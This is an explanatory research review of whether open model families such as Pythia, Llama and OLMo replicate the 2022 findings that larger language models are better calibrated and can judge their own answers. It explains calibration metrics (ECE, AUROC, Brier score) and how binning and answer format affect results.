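# Do open language models know what they know? Testing the 2022 calibration and self-knowledge claims on Pythia, Llama and OLMo

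## What did the 2022 paper claim, and what would count as replicating it?

Given some text, a large language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. When the text is a question, these probabilities can be used to calculate the probability of each possible answer, and the probability of the chosen answer can serve as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that its answers at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Meteorologists have held weather forecasts to this standard since at least the 1960s. Calibration matters for language models because their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones, and a reliable measure of confidence would show users which answers to check.

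In July 2022, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, could judge whether their own answers were right, and could learn to predict which questions they would answer correctly. The aim was honesty, since a system cannot report its confidence faithfully unless something inside it tracks what it gets right.

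Anthropic never released those models, so other researchers can test the claims only on open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. They also need model families that come in several sizes, because most of the claims are about what happens as models grow. The families covered here are Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, Llama from Meta, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

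### The 2022 models and the claims about them

The 2022 series has four models, with 800 million (800M), 3 billion (3B), 12 billion (12B) and 52 billion (52B) parameters. Anthropic trained each on 850 billion tokens, about 10% of them code. All four are base models, trained only to predict the next token. Kadavath and colleagues left out smaller models because these did badly on many of the tests. They also looked briefly at versions that Anthropic had trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards the answers people prefer.

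Their findings break down into claims that others can test:

- Large base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the lettered format, where the prompt lists the options with letters and the model answers with a letter. Calibration improves with size in almost all cases. It improves again when the prompt contains a few worked examples (few-shot) and not just the question (zero-shot). The format is part of the claim: calibration was poorer when the models had to write out the whole answer, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt even the 52B model.
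- Large base models are also well calibrated on whether a given answer is true or false, and this too improves with size. Near 0% and 100% the 52B model was overconfident.
- RLHF models look badly calibrated, but temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one constant, largely repairs this. A constant of 2.5 worked for three different test sets. Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment, report no size trend for it, and warn that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage of a kind that no single constant can undo.
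- A base model can judge its own answers. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular proposed answer is correct. With few-shot prompts it is reasonably calibrated and higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and most measures of it improve with size. Zero-shot, P(True) still separates right from wrong, but its values are poorly calibrated.
- Judging improves faster with size than answering does. The evidence is that the answers with P(True) above 50% are more accurate than the whole set of answers, by a margin that widens as models grow.
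- After further training, a model can predict from the question alone whether it will answer correctly. This prediction is P(IK), for "I know". It is well calibrated on questions like those in its training, and it rises when the prompt includes an article that contains the answer. It carries over to other kinds of task only in part. There its power to separate the questions a model gets right from the others grows with size, while its calibration is often poor.
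- P(IK) reflects something about the particular model, and not only how hard the question is. This rests on a comparison of two 12B models, so it comes with no size trend, and Kadavath and colleagues describe part of the result as mixed.

Kadavath and colleagues caution that a base model learns to imitate human writing, so none of these tests can separate what is true from what people tend to say. Their work on P(True) and P(IK) used five datasets, and they call their observations about trends "limited in power and scope". They also found that models were not noticeably better calibrated on the tasks in BIG Bench, a large collaborative benchmark, where their accuracy was higher.

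### Calibration, ECE, AUROC and the Brier score

Suppose a model answers $N$ questions. For question $i$, let $p_i$ be its confidence, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that

$$P(c = 1 \mid p = x) = x \quad \text{for every } x \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite test can check this at every value of $x$. Researchers therefore sort the answers into groups, called bins, with similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$:

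$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in bin $B_m$, $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence in that bin, and a perfect score is zero. Kadavath and colleagues also report a version that squares the gaps between accuracy and confidence, averages them, and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight.

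AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would not change it.

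The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

A forecaster who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. The score depends on both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so it is a useful summary but a poor guide to which of the two is responsible for a result.

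An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Two models give the same answers to eight questions, five right and three wrong, but Model B's confidence is 0.30 lower than Model A's on every question.

| Question | Answer | Confidence, Model A | Confidence, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 4 | right | 0.96 | 0.66 |
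| 5 | wrong | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 6 | right | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.91 | 0.61 |

Of the 15 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, 14 give the right answer the higher confidence (the exception is question 6 against question 5), so AUROC is 14/15, or 0.93, for both models. If we measure Model A's calibration with ten bins of equal width, all eight answers fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. Their average confidence is 0.95 and their accuracy is 0.63, which makes the ECE 0.33. The Brier score is 0.32, worse than saying 50% every time. Model A's confidences would therefore help a user decide which answers to check first, but would mislead a user who took "95%" at face value.

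In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained their 52B model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, on trivia questions alone, then tested it on arithmetic. AUROC was higher on arithmetic than on trivia (0.928 against 0.864), but the Brier score was worse (0.194 against 0.151). P(IK) still ranked the questions well on arithmetic, but its values were poorly calibrated, and across new tasks they were mostly too low.

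### Why ECE figures from different papers do not share a scale

The formula for ECE leaves several choices open, including how to bin the answers. Kadavath and colleagues sorted answers by confidence and put an equal number into each of ten bins. Zhu, Xu and colleagues tested Pythia and Llama, among other models, in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023). They divided the confidence range from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width.

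Model B in the table shows how much the ECE can depend on the choice of bins. With equal-width bins, all its answers fall between 0.6 and 0.7, where the average confidence of 0.65 nearly matches the accuracy of 0.63. This gives a near-perfect ECE of 0.03. With equal-count bins (two bins of four, since eight answers are too few for ten), the upper four answers have an average confidence of 0.68 and are all right, while the lower four have an average of 0.63 and only one is right. The ECE is then 0.35, the same as Model A's with those two bins. Lowering every confidence by 0.30, the only change from Model A to Model B, therefore appears to fix the miscalibration with equal-width bins but leaves the ECE unchanged with equal-count bins.

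With thousands of questions, the two methods usually give closer results. They can still differ when confidences fall within a narrow range. Zhu and colleagues found, for example, that the confidences of larger Pythia models shrank into a narrower and lower range on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Equal-width ECE then measures little more than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy.

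Another choice is which probabilities to count. Kadavath and colleagues compute ECE from the top answer to each question, but draw their calibration charts from the probabilities of all the options. They note that using only the top answers gives a larger ECE than using all the options. Counting every option on a four-option question adds three lower-ranked ones, which mostly have small probabilities and are mostly wrong, so they reduce the average gap between probability and accuracy. A reader who compares one paper's chart with another paper's ECE may be comparing different quantities.

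A model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, so the answer letters A to D may together receive only half of it. Suppose A gets 0.30, and B, C and D get 0.20 between them. A researcher can report a confidence of 0.30, or can renormalise by dividing by the total of 0.50 and report 0.60. If such answers are right 60% of the time, the renormalised figure is perfectly calibrated and the raw one is 0.30 too low. Renormalising also means that the top one of four options can never fall below 0.25. Kadavath and colleagues refer to a probability distribution among the available options, which suggests renormalised values, but they give no formula for the step.

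Prompts differ as well. Kadavath and colleagues took their few-shot examples at random from the test itself, and for MMLU they mixed subjects freely.

An ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.10 in another therefore does not show which model is better calibrated. Comparisons are informative when a single study tests a small model and a large one with the same method. AUROC and the Brier score need no bins, but they depend on the questions. Small models get almost everything wrong on hard tasks such as programming, and Kadavath and colleagues point out that a small model can then get an excellent Brier score by putting P(True) near zero every time.

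### What Pythia, Llama and OLMo each allow

EleutherAI built Pythia for studies of this kind. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a suite of models built in a similar way at eight sizes (70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B parameters) so that others can study the effect of size. The team trained every model on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order, and released 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each. They also trained a second copy of the suite on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. All sixteen models are base models, so anyone who wants to study instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) on Pythia has to do the tuning first.

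Pythia isolates the effect of model size better than Llama or OLMo does, but its models are weak. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* puts the largest of them at around chance on MMLU, and Zhu and colleagues found all eight only slightly better than random on it. This limits what a calibration result on MMLU can mean, because a model that cannot distinguish the four options will be calibrated if it assigns 25% to each.

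Llama offers much stronger models but much less control. Meta released the first generation in February 2023. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) reports that Meta trained it on publicly available datasets, and that Llama 2 used 40% more data and included a chat version tuned with supervised examples and RLHF. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers base and tuned models at 8B, 70B and 405B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 18 times as many as Anthropic used in 2022. *LLMs4All* (2025) gives a range of 1B to 405B for the Llama 3 generation, including the later 3.2 and 3.3 releases. Meta publishes Llama 3's final weights, but not its training data or pretraining checkpoints. The tuned models are also not independent of one another, which complicates comparisons by size, because Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones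 during tuning.

Llama 4, the newest Llama generation, is of little use for studying size. Its two models, Scout and Maverick, are both mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists the same 17B active parameters for both, out of 109B for Scout and 400B for Maverick, with base and tuned versions of each. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives training data of about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, so the model with more total parameters had roughly half the data. Meta's latest open-weight release drops the Llama name and, according to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), is a single model with 816B parameters, 42B of them active.

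OLMo is the family to use for studying what tuning does because Ai2 publishes the training data and intermediate checkpoints along with the weights. OLMo 2 has core sizes of 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B, each with base and tuned versions, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the models Ai2 released for all four sizes after each stage of tuning: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), and reinforcement learning. It also lists Tülu 3, for which Ai2 took Llama 3.1 8B through a similar sequence and released the steps, partly making up for the intermediate models Meta did not release.

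Ai2 announced Olmo 3 (previously spelled "OLMo") on 20 November 2025 and updated the announcement on 12 December for version 3.1. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes 7B and 32B base models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, with open data and checkpoints for every stage. Three lines of tuning start from the 7B base model. "Think" trains it to reason at length before answering, "Instruct" trains it to answer directly, and "RL-Zero" applies reinforcement learning with no supervised examples first. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows all three, and a calibration study could do the same to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of supervised examples.

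The contrast between base and tuned models is less clean for Olmo 3, though, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" that follow pretraining. The base model still only learns to predict the next token, but some of those tokens come from the sort of text that tuning uses.

Ai2 announced no successor to the main Olmo 3 models between August and November 2026. Outside that line, Ai2 (2026) introduced Olmo Hybrid, a 7B family with a different architecture, in March. On 30 November, Ai2 released Olmicro, which it explicitly presents as a successor to Pythia. Olmicro has five base models from 275M to 2.7B, with 1,707 checkpoints in total. Even the smallest answers multiple-choice questions well above chance, which removes Pythia's main weakness. But the larger models also trained on more tokens,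 from 423 billion for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest, so a difference between two of them could come from size or from the amount of data. Comparing checkpoints at equal token counts would help, although a checkpoint from midway through a long run is not quite equivalent to a model whose training was planned to end there.

| Suite | Base model sizes | Pretraining tokens | Training data | Pretraining checkpoints | Tuned versions |
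|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 800M, 3B, 12B, 52B | 850 billion | closed | not released | RLHF, not released |
| Pythia | eight, 70M to 12B | 300 billion | open, same order for all | 154 per model | none |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | about 15 trillion | closed | not released | final version only |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | several trillion | open | released | after each stage |
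| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | up to 5.9 trillion | open | released | after each stage |
| Olmicro | five, 275M to 2.7B | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion | open | 1,707 in all | none |

None of these suites closely matches the 2022 series. Pythia overlaps with it only up to 12B, and OLMo 2, which goes up to 32B, comes closest in size range. One suite also can't be used to extend another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) treats OLMo 2 as a separate check rather than another point on Pythia's size axis, because the two differ in architecture, tokenizer, data, optimizer and training schedule.

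Parameter counts also don't show how much training has changed. A common rough measure of training compute is parameters multiplied by tokens. By that measure, the 52B model of 2022 used about 12 times as much compute as the largest Pythia and about as much as Olmo 3 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B used nearly three times as much as the 52B model. Kadavath and colleagues usually discuss size and capability together, and the two rose together in their series, but in newer suites one can rise without the other. If capability drives calibration, a modern 7B model should already be well calibrated in the lettered format, and 32B or 70B models may show little further improvement.

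### Direct replication and tests of the general claim

A direct replication keeps the protocol and changes only the models. The multiple-choice claim requires base models of several sizes built the same way, lettered prompts, the 2022 test sets (including BIG Bench and MMLU), few-shot examples from the same tests, and ECE computed from the top answers in ten equal-count bins. Testing P(True) requires showing a model one of its own sampled answers and asking whether that answer is true, with 20 worked examples in the prompt. Testing P(IK) requires retraining the whole model, with an added output, to predict how many of 30 sampled answers to a question will be right. OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 would both work in place of Anthropic's models, with the reservations above.

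Most of the evidence from open models comes from researchers who tested a general claim, such as that larger models are better calibrated, with their own tasks, prompts and measures. Zhu and colleagues ran all eight Pythia sizes on three tasks: predicting the next token in passages from the Pile, producing the first token of a name in text from Wikipedia, and answering MMLU questions. They measured calibration using bins of equal width. Of the three tasks, only MMLU was also in the 2022 paper, and the Pythia models barely beat chance on it.

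Such a test can support the general claim more strongly than a direct replication would, because a pattern that survives a change of task and measure is less likely to be an accident of one laboratory's setup. A negative result is harder to interpret. It could mean that the claim is wrong, that the models were too weak, that the method of calculating ECE hid the trend, or that the prompt format caused the poor calibration. In the cloze format, the prompt lists no options, and researchers score each answer by the probability of its full text. Poor calibration in this format would not count against the 2022 claim, because Kadavath and colleagues wrote that they would not expect calibrated answers from a model that had not seen the options.

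## Are larger open base models better calibrated on multiple-choice questions?

Larger open base models are mostly better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as they can answer the questions at all and the prompt contains a few worked examples. The best support comes from Llama. Pythia gives the cleanest control over size, but its models were close to guessing on MMLU, so their falling ECE is weaker evidence of better calibration than it seems. There appears to be no published test for OLMo.

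### The 2022 result

Kadavath and colleagues tested their four models on every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, as well as on MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). All the questions were in the lettered format.

On BIG-Bench, ECE fell as the models grew from 800M to 52B parameters. The large models were also well calibrated on the other four tests, even on LogiQA, where language models do badly. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA in other formats, but Kadavath and colleagues saw no such decline when the prompt showed the answer options.

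Before Kadavath and colleagues' work, the BIG-Bench collaboration had already reported that calibration improves with model size, and the Gopher team had found promising calibration on MMLU. Kadavath and colleagues added a wider range of tests and a question format in which the pattern held in almost all cases. They published the trend as charts, so later researchers can compare its direction with their own results more easily than its magnitude.

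Larger models are also more accurate, so their better calibration might be a by-product of accuracy. Accuracy and ECE show no visible correlation across BIG-Bench tasks, but this does not rule out the explanation, because the two could still be related across model sizes. Since accuracy and calibration improved together as the models grew, four models from a single series cannot show whether one caused the other.

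### Eight sizes of Pythia

Zhu and colleagues tested the eight Pythia models on next-token prediction, fact generation and MMLU, drawing 100,000 samples for each of the first two tasks. For next-token prediction, they picked a random position in each passage from the Pile and checked whether the model predicted the original token. For fact generation, they used T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia text with labelled names. A model that gets the first token of a name right can usually complete it. For MMLU, they used the lettered format with five worked examples.

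Size made little difference to the calibration of next-token predictions. Every model had an ECE below 0.1, and the smallest was nearly as well calibrated as the largest. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a large, varied training corpus makes it hard for a model to become overconfident about ordinary text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) also found little miscalibration. Recalibrating the next-token probabilities of 45 checkpoints from Pythia and three other model families reduced log loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises, by less than 0.34%, so a larger model has almost no miscalibration left to correct.

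Model size had a clearer effect on fact generation, where both accuracy and calibration improved as the models grew. On MMLU, accuracy stayed close to chance, while expected calibration error (ECE) fell with every increase in size.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a single model, Pythia-1.4B, at several points in its training: after 256 and 512 steps, at 2,000 steps and each doubling after that, and at the last step, 143,000. In next-token prediction, accuracy and calibration both improved early on. After that, ECE stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so a model can be well calibrated while it still has much to learn. When generating facts, the checkpoints from before step 1,000 got almost nothing right at any level of confidence. On MMLU, accuracy barely moved and ECE kept falling, as they did with increasing model size, except that ECE rose at the final checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues mention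 overfitting as a possible cause, but with one model and accuracy near chance, the rise could just as well be noise.

Zhu and colleagues then repeated the experiments on four other families. Calibration improved with every increase in size for Llama 2, Meta's older OPT models and Google's FLAN-T5, but FLAN-T5 is instruction-tuned, so its result isn't evidence about base models. The first generation of LLaMA had outliers. They conclude that something other than size may influence the trend, and that a firm answer would require models at more closely spaced sizes. Llama 2 is the most useful of the four because it scores well above chance on MMLU, but it comes in only a few sizes.

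### A model can be calibrated and know nothing

The larger Pythia models' confidence on MMLU is lower and falls in a narrower range. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that these models may be "more aware of their own capability", even though they still can't solve the problems. A much less interesting explanation also fits the numbers.

Suppose three models each answer 1,000 questions with four options. Model A picks a letter at random and always gives it 45% confidence. Model B gives every option 25% and also picks at random. Model C does better than chance on 100 of the questions, answering them with 60% confidence and getting 60 right. On the other 900, it gives every option 25%, picks at random like Model B, and gets 225 right.

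| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: random letter, 45% confidence | 25% | 0.20 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| B: 25% on every option | 25% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| C: some knowledge of 100 questions | 28.5% | 0 | 0.193 | 0.58 |

The change from A to B resembles the change from a small Pythia model to a large one. Accuracy stays at chance, confidence falls, and the calibration error disappears. But B is better calibrated only because it is less overconfident, and its confidence is no better than A's at distinguishing the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.

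ECE does not distinguish Model B from Model C, since both have a perfect score of zero. The Brier score is even slightly better for B, because it is harder to predict whether an answer is right when the chance is 60% than when it is 25%. AUROC does separate them. When each of Model C's right answers is paired with each of its wrong ones, the right answer has higher confidence in 20% of pairs, lower confidence in 4%, and equal confidence in 76%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.58. Model B's confidence never varies, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.50.

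Others have pointed out the same problem. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a predictor can ignore the context, always give each token its overall frequency in the language, and still be fully calibrated. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that ECE can be deceptively low when a model's confidence clusters near its average accuracy, even though such confidence no longer helps to decide which answers to trust.

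Zhu and colleagues report accuracy and ECE but not AUROC, so we cannot tell from those scores whether the larger Pythia models are more like B or like C. Nor can we tell from the narrow range of confidence, because confidence can still rank answers usefully within a narrow range. However, Zhu and colleagues describe their MMLU charts of accuracy against confidence as "very messy". That fits B better, because accuracy would rise steadily with confidence if confidence tracked correctness.

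The safest reading of the MMLU result is that larger Pythia models are less overconfident on a test they cannot do. This is still an improvement, since a user who sees 27% confidence will not be misled, but it falls well short of awareness. The fact-generation result is better evidence for the general claim, because accuracy rose along with calibration and the improvement cannot have come from confidence falling towards chance.

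The missing AUROC figures would be easy to compute, since all the Pythia weights are public. Such figures exist for tuned chat models. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.58 between model size and AUROC, which its authors call weak. They suspect that extra parameters help only by making the model more capable overall.

### Accuracy alone can lower ECE

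The opposite problem affects models that do improve on the test. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show it with a simple case. If a model has the same confidence $q$ in every answer, and its accuracy is $a$, then

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|.$$

ECE can therefore shrink because confidence falls towards accuracy, as with Pythia on MMLU, or because accuracy rises towards a confidence that stays the same. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a clear case of the second kind, in models that had to state their confidence in words or numbers. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task, regardless of model size, and ECE fell with size only because the larger models got more answers right.

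Yang and colleagues propose three ways to control for accuracy when comparing models' calibration. The first is to compare a small and a large model only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which kept a median of 78% of the questions. The second is to give more weight to the more accurate model's wrong answers, and less to its right ones, until its accuracy matches the other model's. The third is to have both models judge the same pool of candidate answers, which includes an answer from each. They tested these controls on several model pairs, including Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Many of the apparent advantages in calibration shrank, and often the model that had looked better calibrated came out worse.

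These reversals do not refute the 2022 claim. Yang and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model for it, by P(True), or by agreement among repeated answers, not by the probability of an answer letter. Reweighting can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. A model with 80% confidence and 80% accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but if we reweight its answers until its accuracy is 50%, its ECE becomes 0.30. Reporting AUROC next to ECE avoids this problem, although AUROC also depends on how hard the questions are.

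### Llama and Llama 2 on seven tasks

The closest thing to a direct replication on open models is *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023). He, Cui and colleagues tested base models from the first two Llama generations, from 7B to 70B parameters, along with tuned versions. Of their seven tasks, MMLU, TruthfulQA and LogiQA were also in the 2022 paper. The other four were HellaSwag (choosing how a sentence or scene continues), OpenbookQA (elementary science), CivilComments (whether a comment is toxic) and IMDB (whether a film review is positive).

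He et al. turned every item into a question with lettered answers and asked it zero-shot and with five worked examples, or fewer where five would not fit. They lettered the answers in two styles, "A" and "(A)", and ran the few-shot tests with three selections or orders of examples. They computed ECE from the model's confidence in its top answer, using ten equal-sized bins.

On average across all tasks and both styles, the base models were best calibrated when they were large and had examples to follow. He and colleagues say this agrees with the 2022 paper. The results for single tasks also support it. ECE varied least with the choice of examples in the large base models, and the largest, Llama 2 70B, was the most consistently well calibrated once it had examples of how to answer.

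The size trend is much less clear without examples. Size lowered ECE more with five examples than with none, so the gap between zero-shot and five-shot ECE was widest for the large models. Part of the reason is that He and colleagues defined confidence as the raw probability of the chosen letter, without renormalising. On MMLU with the plain "A" style, base models often gave most of their probability to tokens that were not answer letters, so their confidence was too low even if they divided the rest sensibly among the options. Five examples taught them to begin with a letter, which removed most of the problem.

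Renormalising would have removed much of this effect. Müller and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral Small 3.1, a 24B model, was much better calibrated after renormalising. They conclude that the raw probabilities mostly reflect how well a model has understood that it should answer with a letter. The zero-shot results from He and colleagues therefore reflect both how well a model judges the options and how readily it answers in the expected form, and both may change with size. Their five-shot results are the better test of the 2022 claim.

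An average over seven tasks can hide a task on which the trend fails, and it may also hide irregularities like the ones Zhu and colleagues found in the first LLaMA models. Llama 2 was trained on more data than the first generation, so the two generations differ in more than size. The trend also may not extend beyond answer letters, since *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found no improvement in calibration with size when base models answered in their own words.

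Nair (2024), *rl-llm-calibration-test*, shares code from a University of Tübingen project that set out to replicate parts of the 2022 paper. The project runs Llama 2 on MMLU, LogiQA and TruthfulQA, and on three open-ended datasets converted to multiple choice. According to the repository's summary, calibration improved with model size. The code has not changed since April 2024, and the project's front page explains how to run the experiments but gives no results, so the project adds little to the evidence.

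### Newer base models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) has the most recent figures for base models. The paper reports results for a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on MMLU, using a lettered prompt without worked examples and ten equal-width bins. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the Brier score, $a(1-a)$, of a forecaster who assigns every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy $a$. Such a forecaster would have an ECE of zero but could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

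| Base model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.171 | 0.234 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.171 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.114 | 0.151 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 | 0.250 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.142 | 0.197 |

ECE is slightly lower for the larger Llama and Qwen models, but these differences are too small to mean much. It is clearly higher for the larger Gemma. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/285 (62.8% is 179 right answers out of 285, for example), which suggests that the test used only five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even the accuracy figures are uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

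The Gemma result is large enough to take seriously, but the answer format may explain it. Müller and colleagues had to exclude the same base model from their test of letter probabilities because none of the answer letters were among its 20 most probable first tokens. If the model also gave the letters little probability in the test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, its confidence would have been too low for the same reason as Llama's in the zero-shot tests. The figures Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues published do not show whether this happened.

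All six models have Brier scores well below that of the constant forecast, so their confidence carries information about which answers are right. Nobody has shown this for Pythia on MMLU. The advantage over the constant forecast also grows with size in every family: from 27% to 36% for Llama, from 22% to 25% for Qwen and from 21% to 28% for Gemma. This comparison assumes that the Brier scores cover only the chosen answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a calculation over all four options, but some of their scores for tuned models are higher than that calculation could produce.

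On these figures, modern base models of 4B to 8B parameters are already well calibrated on MMLU, so larger ones have little room to reduce ECE. This is expected if capability drives calibration. The 2022 trend began with an 800M model, so it may be hard to reproduce by comparing an 8B model with a 70B one. The larger models still seem better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, but with only two sizes per family and so few questions, more testing is needed to establish a trend.

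### No test on OLMo

Nobody appears to have compared multiple-choice calibration across different sizes of base OLMo 2 or Olmo 3 models. The closest work is *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), which covers Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B. It uses trivia questions from TriviaQA and Jeopardy and trains small add-on modules to produce the confidence, so its results are little evidence of how well calibrated the probabilities are that an unmodified base model assigns to answer letters.

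OLMo 2 would suit the missing test well, but according to its technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the smallest model (1B) barely beats chance on MMLU after the first and longest stage of pretraining. A low ECE at that point would have the same weakness as Pythia's. A second stage, on a selected mix of data, improved the 1B model's benchmark results by 37.0% but the 32B model's by only 12.3%. The size trend could therefore differ before and after that stage, so a good test would measure accuracy, ECE and AUROC at both points.

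## How much does the answer format change the result?

The same base model can look well calibrated in one answer format and badly underconfident in another, even though its knowledge is the same. Many small models can't answer multiple-choice questions by letter, so comparing model sizes in that format partly measures the ability to use the format rather than calibration.

### One question in each format

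Kadavath and colleagues asked their models multiple-choice questions in four formats. The table shows each format with an invented question, "What is the capital of Australia?", and adds the cloze format for comparison.

| Format | What follows the question in the prompt | What the model must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered | (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne | "(B)" |
| BIG-Bench default | the same three options, each marked "choice:" and without a letter | "Canberra" |
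| None of the above | (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) none of the above | "(B)" |
| True/False | a proposed answer, "Canberra", then (A) True, (B) False | "(A)" |
| Cloze | nothing | researchers score the text of each option |

In BIG-Bench's default format, the model sees the options but has to write out the whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues found poorer calibration in this format than when the model answers with just a letter. They published this comparison, too, only as a chart.

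*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* replaced option D on MMLU with "none of the above", so that became the right answer wherever D had been right. Accuracy fell sharply, and calibration on option D became much worse. Even the 52B model was strongly biased against choosing "none of the above", and neither five nor twenty worked examples removed the bias.

This test was meant to find out whether a model knows that an option is right or only that it looks better than the others. The result was poor, but the 52B model was well calibrated, except near 0% and 100%, in the True/False format, which also requires judging a single answer. The poor result therefore may not mean that the models could only compare options. For the True/False test, Kadavath and colleagues used each question twice, once with the right answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one.

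"None of the above" may be harder because it depends on several judgements at once. If a model gives each of three wrong options a 15% chance of being right, each judgement is reasonable, but only 55% is left for "none of the above". This could explain some of the bias, though the 2022 experiments did not test it.

### Why full-text answers spoil calibration

Unlike the letter of a multiple-choice option, a written answer can be worded in many ways. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and a longer phrase that identifies him as the first US president. A model divides its probability among all such wordings, but researchers using the cloze format count only one.

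Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia would answer Canberra 80% of the time and Sydney 20%, counting all wordings, and is right on 80% of such questions. It gives the exact text "Canberra" a probability of 0.30 and other wordings of that answer 0.50. It gives "Sydney" 0.15 and its other wordings 0.05. The cloze confidence is then 0.30, which is far too low. Dividing by the total for the two exact texts gives 0.30/0.45, or 0.67, which is still too low because a larger share of Canberra's probability went to other wordings. On another question, the wrong answer might lose the larger share, and the confidence would be too high.

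Length causes a further problem. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a standard from Ai2 for testing language models, compare four ways to score an answer $a$ to a question $q$:

- the log-probability itself, $\ln P(a \mid q)$
- the log-probability divided by the number of tokens in the answer
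- the log-probability divided by the number of characters
- $\ln \dfrac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid u)}$, where $u$ is a prompt that contains only the word "Answer:", so that an answer gets credit only for what the question adds to its probability.

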